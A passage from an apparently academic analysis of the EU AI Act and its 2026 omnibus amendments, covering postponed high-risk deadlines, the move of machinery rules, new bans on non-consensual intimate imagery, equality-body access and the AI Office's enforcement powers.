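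Almada and Radu fear that weak standards could also do damage outside the EU. Big companies often follow EU rules everywhere because separate versions of a product cost more, and other governments copy those rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels Effect. If a European standard covers only the measurable part of a right, companies and the public elsewhere may assume that any system that meets it respects the whole right. In a 2025 chapter, Almada suggests that the Act will probably have less influence than the GDPR because it relies on institutions and political compromises peculiar to the EU. If so, the damage abroad would be smaller too.

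### What came with the product method

Almada's chapter shows how path dependence, in which earlier choices narrow later ones, shaped the Act. In 2019 a group of experts convened by the Commission recommended an approach based on principles and adapted to each sector. Public concern was largely about the abuse of power. In the Netherlands, authorities using an automated risk system had falsely accused tens of thousands of people of childcare benefits fraud. A government had wronged its citizens, which is not naturally described as a product defect. But the Commission used the EU's existing single-market powers and its method for regulating goods.

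Because the Act reserves outside assessment mainly for AI in products such as lifts, Kaminski and Selbst infer that it puts health and safety ahead of fundamental rights.

The product-safety method also came with its own authorities. By late 2024, according to Kaminski and Selbst, Finland planned to rely on ten existing market surveillance authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the contact point. Officials who have spent their careers on faulty equipment may look for malfunctions and miss discrimination by a CV-screening tool that works as designed. But governments can choose other authorities. Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency, Luxembourg and Malta turned to their data protection authorities, and Poland and Romania planned new bodies. The method makes product-safety habits likely but not inevitable, though this variety could mean that the same tool is treated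 very differently in different countries.

Courts might correct those habits, but the Act gives them fewer opportunities than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, people can sue a company or a data protection authority, and national courts can then refer questions to the Court of Justice. The AI Act creates no right to sue a provider or a market surveillance authority, so people who want to sue must rely on other laws. Some cases will still reach the Court of Justice. In a dispute about mobile phone bills, a court in Sofia asked it whether the Act's right to an explanation lets customers find out how software calculated what they owed.

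There is still a strong case for using the existing system. Almada's chapter mentions decades of experience with product safety, and manufacturers already know the procedures. A new agency for AI and rights would have needed years to build up staff, and companies would have had to guess at its approach. The Act also gives market surveillance authorities powers that a court hearing one applicant's claim does not normally have. These authorities can demand information, order changes, fine a provider and restrict a system's access to the market. Under Article 82, they can act even when a high-risk system complies with the Act, if it still presents a risk to fundamental rights.

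These powers suit harms that a risk estimate is likely to miss. If 200 people each lose a place on a shortlist, few will sue, and a court may help only those who do. An inspector who finds the pattern can have the tool changed for every future applicant. Detection is the weak point, so authorities would benefit from hiring people who can recognise discrimination in data and from working closely with equality bodies.

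The product method also limits what national governments can do if the Act proves too weak. They generally cannot add their own rules to a harmonising law. Under Recital 1, they may restrict how companies develop, sell or use AI systems only where the Act expressly allows it. For example, a national rule requiring an independent auditor to check every CV-screening tool for bias before sale would almost certainly conflict with the Act, which lets providers assess these tools themselves.

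Uniform rules also have advantages for rights. They protect applicants in countries that would not have passed a law on AI, and providers cannot avoid them by moving to the most lenient member state. The Act also leaves some room for stricter national laws. Governments may further restrict remote biometric identification and adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, although it is unclear whether job applicants count as workers. As Almada notes, they can also legislate on matters the Act does not cover. National equality law still applies to the employer's decision.

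Beyond that, a government would have to rely on the general exceptions in Article 114 TFEU. To introduce a stricter rule after harmonisation, it must present new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and show that the problem is specific to its own country. A recruitment tool that discriminates in the same way in all 27 member states would hardly meet those conditions, though a dangerous chemical in a factory might.

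## The 2026 amendments and how they bear on the argument

The AI omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the AI Act before the main duties for high-risk systems had begun to apply. Almada and Petit published their article nine months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, so they do not assess it there. Applying the article's three themes to the new law extends their argument, and they might weigh the evidence differently.

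### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under its proposal, the duties for the uses in Annex III would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. The duties for AI in Annex I products would have started twelve months after the confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation and turned the deadlines into fixed starting dates. Firms can now plan around fixed dates, but the duties will start even if the standards are still missing.

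In the preamble to their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late preparation. Standards bodies had fallen behind, and member states had been slow to appoint authorities and arrange for conformity assessment. The result was "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

Civil society groups and trade unions condemned the wider package in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. The European consumer organisation BEUC responded the same day with *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), in which it criticises the delay and Parliament's plan to stop treating many products with built-in AI, including toys, smartwatches and medical devices, as high-risk. BEUC argues that this plan would leave risks specific to AI unaddressed.

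The Commission had wanted to abolish the duty to register AI systems for providers that use Article 6(3) to declare a listed system not high-risk. BEUC welcomed Parliament's decision to keep the duty. The final law also keeps it but removes the short summary of the provider's reasons from the register entry. The entry must still name the Article 6(3) condition on which the provider relies, for example that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. A journalist can therefore look up which exemption a firm claims but not why, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

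The products in Annex I became the main point of dispute and, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed an agreement expected in late April. The European Parliament (2026) records that the compromise it approved on 16 June replaced its March amendments. The Council agreed on 29 June. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III would have begun.

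| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

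The delay also enlarges an exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the preamble, one lawful sale before that date covers every later copy of the same model. A firm that sells its first CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. If a city council uses the tool, the firm and the council must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption suits a product such as a saw, which may stay the same for years. But software firms update their products all the time, so how long their systems stay exempt depends largely on which updates count as significant.

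### Late standards and the pacing problem

The legislators did not attribute the postponement to any change in AI, although it looks like an example of law failing to keep up with technology. When a government has not yet appointed an inspector, the delay has nothing to do with how fast language models improve.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their draft standard on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025, when they also announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. In July 2026 the legislators still cited "the delayed availability of standards" as a reason for postponing the duties.

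The original timetable would have been optimistic for any product. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a European standard takes six years on average. At that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in 2029, but the Act allowed little more than three years. The delay is therefore better evidence of slow administration than of rapid change in the technology.

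It still supports the pacing argument in a narrower way. Standards are supposed to keep the Act up to date, but if they take six years, they may prescribe tests for a kind of system that firms no longer sell. ChatGPT was less than six months old when the Commission requested the standards.

The bans on sexual images are a clearer case of technology developing faster than the Act. The preamble justifies them by citing "technological and societal developments" since 2024, including the spread of apps that undress people in photographs. The Commission cannot ban a practice by delegated act, so the bans required a new law. The legislators managed this within months, but they had the advantage of an amending law already under negotiation.

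The omnibus also partly fixes the poor fit between the rules for general-purpose AI and those for high-risk systems. Article 25 obliges the original provider of an AI system to help a company that turns it into a high-risk one. The new text specifies that the provider must supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and refusing can now lead to a fine. But the provider still has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer could probably avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, in which case the amendment would not help a retail chain that used the chatbot to rank job applicants.

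### AI inside regulated products

Annex I has two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside those products' own safety laws. Very little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into those products' own laws. The omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B. Eleven other laws stay in Section A, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

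The maker of a saw with a camera that stops the blade when it detects a hand will find nearly all its duties in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for such AI to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight, and give a consistent level of protection. Yet the amended regulation calls them "health and safety requirements".

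That description fits well if the camera recognises dark-skinned hands less reliably, because the discriminatory flaw also causes injuries, but less well if the camera records how often each worker leaves the machine. Article 9 of the AI Act would have required the maker to consider the workers' privacy as well as their physical safety, and the Commission may or may not carry that duty over. The workers also lose the AI Act's complaint procedure for such a machine, though separate software for monitoring staff remains high-risk under Annex III.

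Path dependence is one explanation for why lawmakers went back to machinery's own rules and inspectors, which existed long before the AI Act. But the move could also be a way of respecting the differences between the product safety and fundamental rights traditions, as Almada and Petit ask. The main risk from AI that controls a blade guard is physical injury, which safety law is good at preventing. For most machines, the loss to fundamental rights will probably be small.

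The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the AI Act's duties for products under the laws that stay in Section A, such as medical devices and toys. The limits may cover most of a provider's duties, from risk management to the quality system. They are lawful only where the product law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. A skin-cancer detector that fails more often on dark skin is a problem under medical-device law as well as the AI Act. But if the Commission compared only how the laws deal with injuries and wrong diagnoses, it could find them equivalent even if the product law did not protect dignity or privacy. Article 2(13) mentions fundamental rights alongside health and safety, so a court would have grounds to reject such a comparison.

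Article 6(1c) is a smaller change and a better illustration of the regulatory lens. AI in an Annex I product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under the new paragraph, an assessment does not count if the law requires it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The paragraph's examples, radio spectrum use and electromagnetic interference, are sensible exclusions, but the wording seems to cover privacy as well. Under the radio equipment rules, the maker of a connected baby monitor may need an assessment by a notified body because it has not fully applied the standards on personal data. That assessment would no longer count towards classifying the monitor's AI as high-risk, although its purpose is to protect a fundamental right. This strengthens Kaminski and Selbst's inference that the Act puts health and safety first.

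The final text removes much less from the AI Act than the proposal that BEUC opposed in March. Toys and medical devices remain under the Act. So do smartwatches in principle, but Article 6(1c) excludes any that need third-party assessment only because of their radio functions. Machinery is the only whole category removed, and it was not among BEUC's examples. The Commission could later reduce the duties for the remaining categories through Article 2(13), so BEUC's concern still applies.

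Neither Article 2(13) nor Article 6(1c) affects tools that are high-risk because of their use in recruitment, education or policing, where risks to rights are greatest. For those uses, the main drawback of the omnibus is the sixteen-month delay, compared with twelve months for products.

### Bans that protect a right directly

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans protect dignity and privacy without first requiring providers to estimate how often a harm occurs and how serious it is.

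The legislators themselves applied the Charter's test for restricting rights. In the preamble to the amendments, they acknowledge that the new bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and they explain why the restriction is proportionate. The ban on intimate images, for example, covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and does not apply if they consent.

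An app whose purpose is to undress people without their consent is unlawful outright. For an ordinary image generator, the test comes from product safety. Its provider breaks the law if abusive images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

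According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Compliance therefore again depends partly on probability. A provider with good safeguards may comply even if its system occasionally produces an abusive image, though the person in that image suffers the full harm. She must seek compensation under national law, which the bans do not change.

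Even so, this combination of rights and product safety is better than the one in Article 9. The legislators decided which harm counts and left providers to work out the safeguards, whereas under Article 9 the maker of a CV-screening tool decides how to describe the harm and how much of it to accept. But the new approach would be harder to apply to indirect discrimination. Consent usually settles whether an intimate image is wrongful, while the same ranking rule may be lawful for one employer and unlawful for another.

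### Equality bodies and the AI Office

Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to information about AI systems. Under the 2024 wording, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, they could demand documents about high-risk systems in Annex III and had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Under the new wording, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must send the request to that authority. The authority must provide the material without undue delay, and obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

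An equality body investigating age bias in a CV-screening tool would therefore have to go through a product inspector to use this power. That could slow the investigation, and an inspector who misunderstands discrimination could ask the firm for the wrong files. However, the body can now ask for "any information or documentation", in machine-readable form, and its requests are no longer limited to systems in Annex III. The inspector and the equality body must also help each other, which could teach inspectors to recognise discrimination. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to approach a firm directly.

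The new Article 77 is probably a modest improvement, but it will be of limited use for now. The provider of a CV-screening tool does not have to write the technical documentation until December 2027, so an equality body that requests it before then may receive little.

The omnibus also makes it easier to look for discrimination. Article 4a lets deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. A retail chain could use the provision to check whether its tool ranks applicants from an ethnic minority lower, though Article 4a expressly creates no duty to do so.

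The larger institutional change is in Article 75, which makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep supervision of several areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. For example, a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model, but the AI Office supervises one that the model's developer builds and sells itself.

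The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and impose fines. To enforce an order, it can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also close a case by making a company's promises binding, as the Commission does in competition law. By giving the office these powers, lawmakers moved some of the most widely used AI systems away from the national inspectors that came with the product safety method, which weakens any strong claim of path dependence. A central office is also better placed to notice when one company's tool disadvantages the same group in several countries.

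Rejected applicants gain less, because they can complain to the AI Office, which may investigate but does not have to. A national authority that makes a reasoned request is entitled to an answer within four months, but the new articles set no such deadline for answering an individual. The right to see the case file belongs to the company under investigation.

### Reform of the framework itself

The Commission is also revising the product-safety framework on which the AI Act depends. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes three planned reviews, covering the New Legislative Framework, market surveillance and standard-setting, which together form a "European product act". The European Commission (2026) expected to propose the new framework and the market surveillance rules in the third quarter of 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* (2026) supports revising the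 three laws together.

By September the Commission was preparing a law against illegal imports. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reports that the draft included centralised enforcement and a fee to pay for market surveillance. Both ideas address weaknesses that matter for AI, though the draft is mainly about goods from China.

The standards proposal followed on 6 October. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission wants to set clearer deadlines, make wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, and cut average development time from six years to four. The proposal would also strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include civil society and academics, and guarantee free access to standards that support EU law. Faster development may conflict with wider participation, since equality lawyers and groups for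 older workers need time to follow a technical committee's work. Parliament and the Council still have to agree. Even with a four-year average, a request made in May 2023 would not have produced AI standards until the spring of 2027, nine months after the Act first required them.
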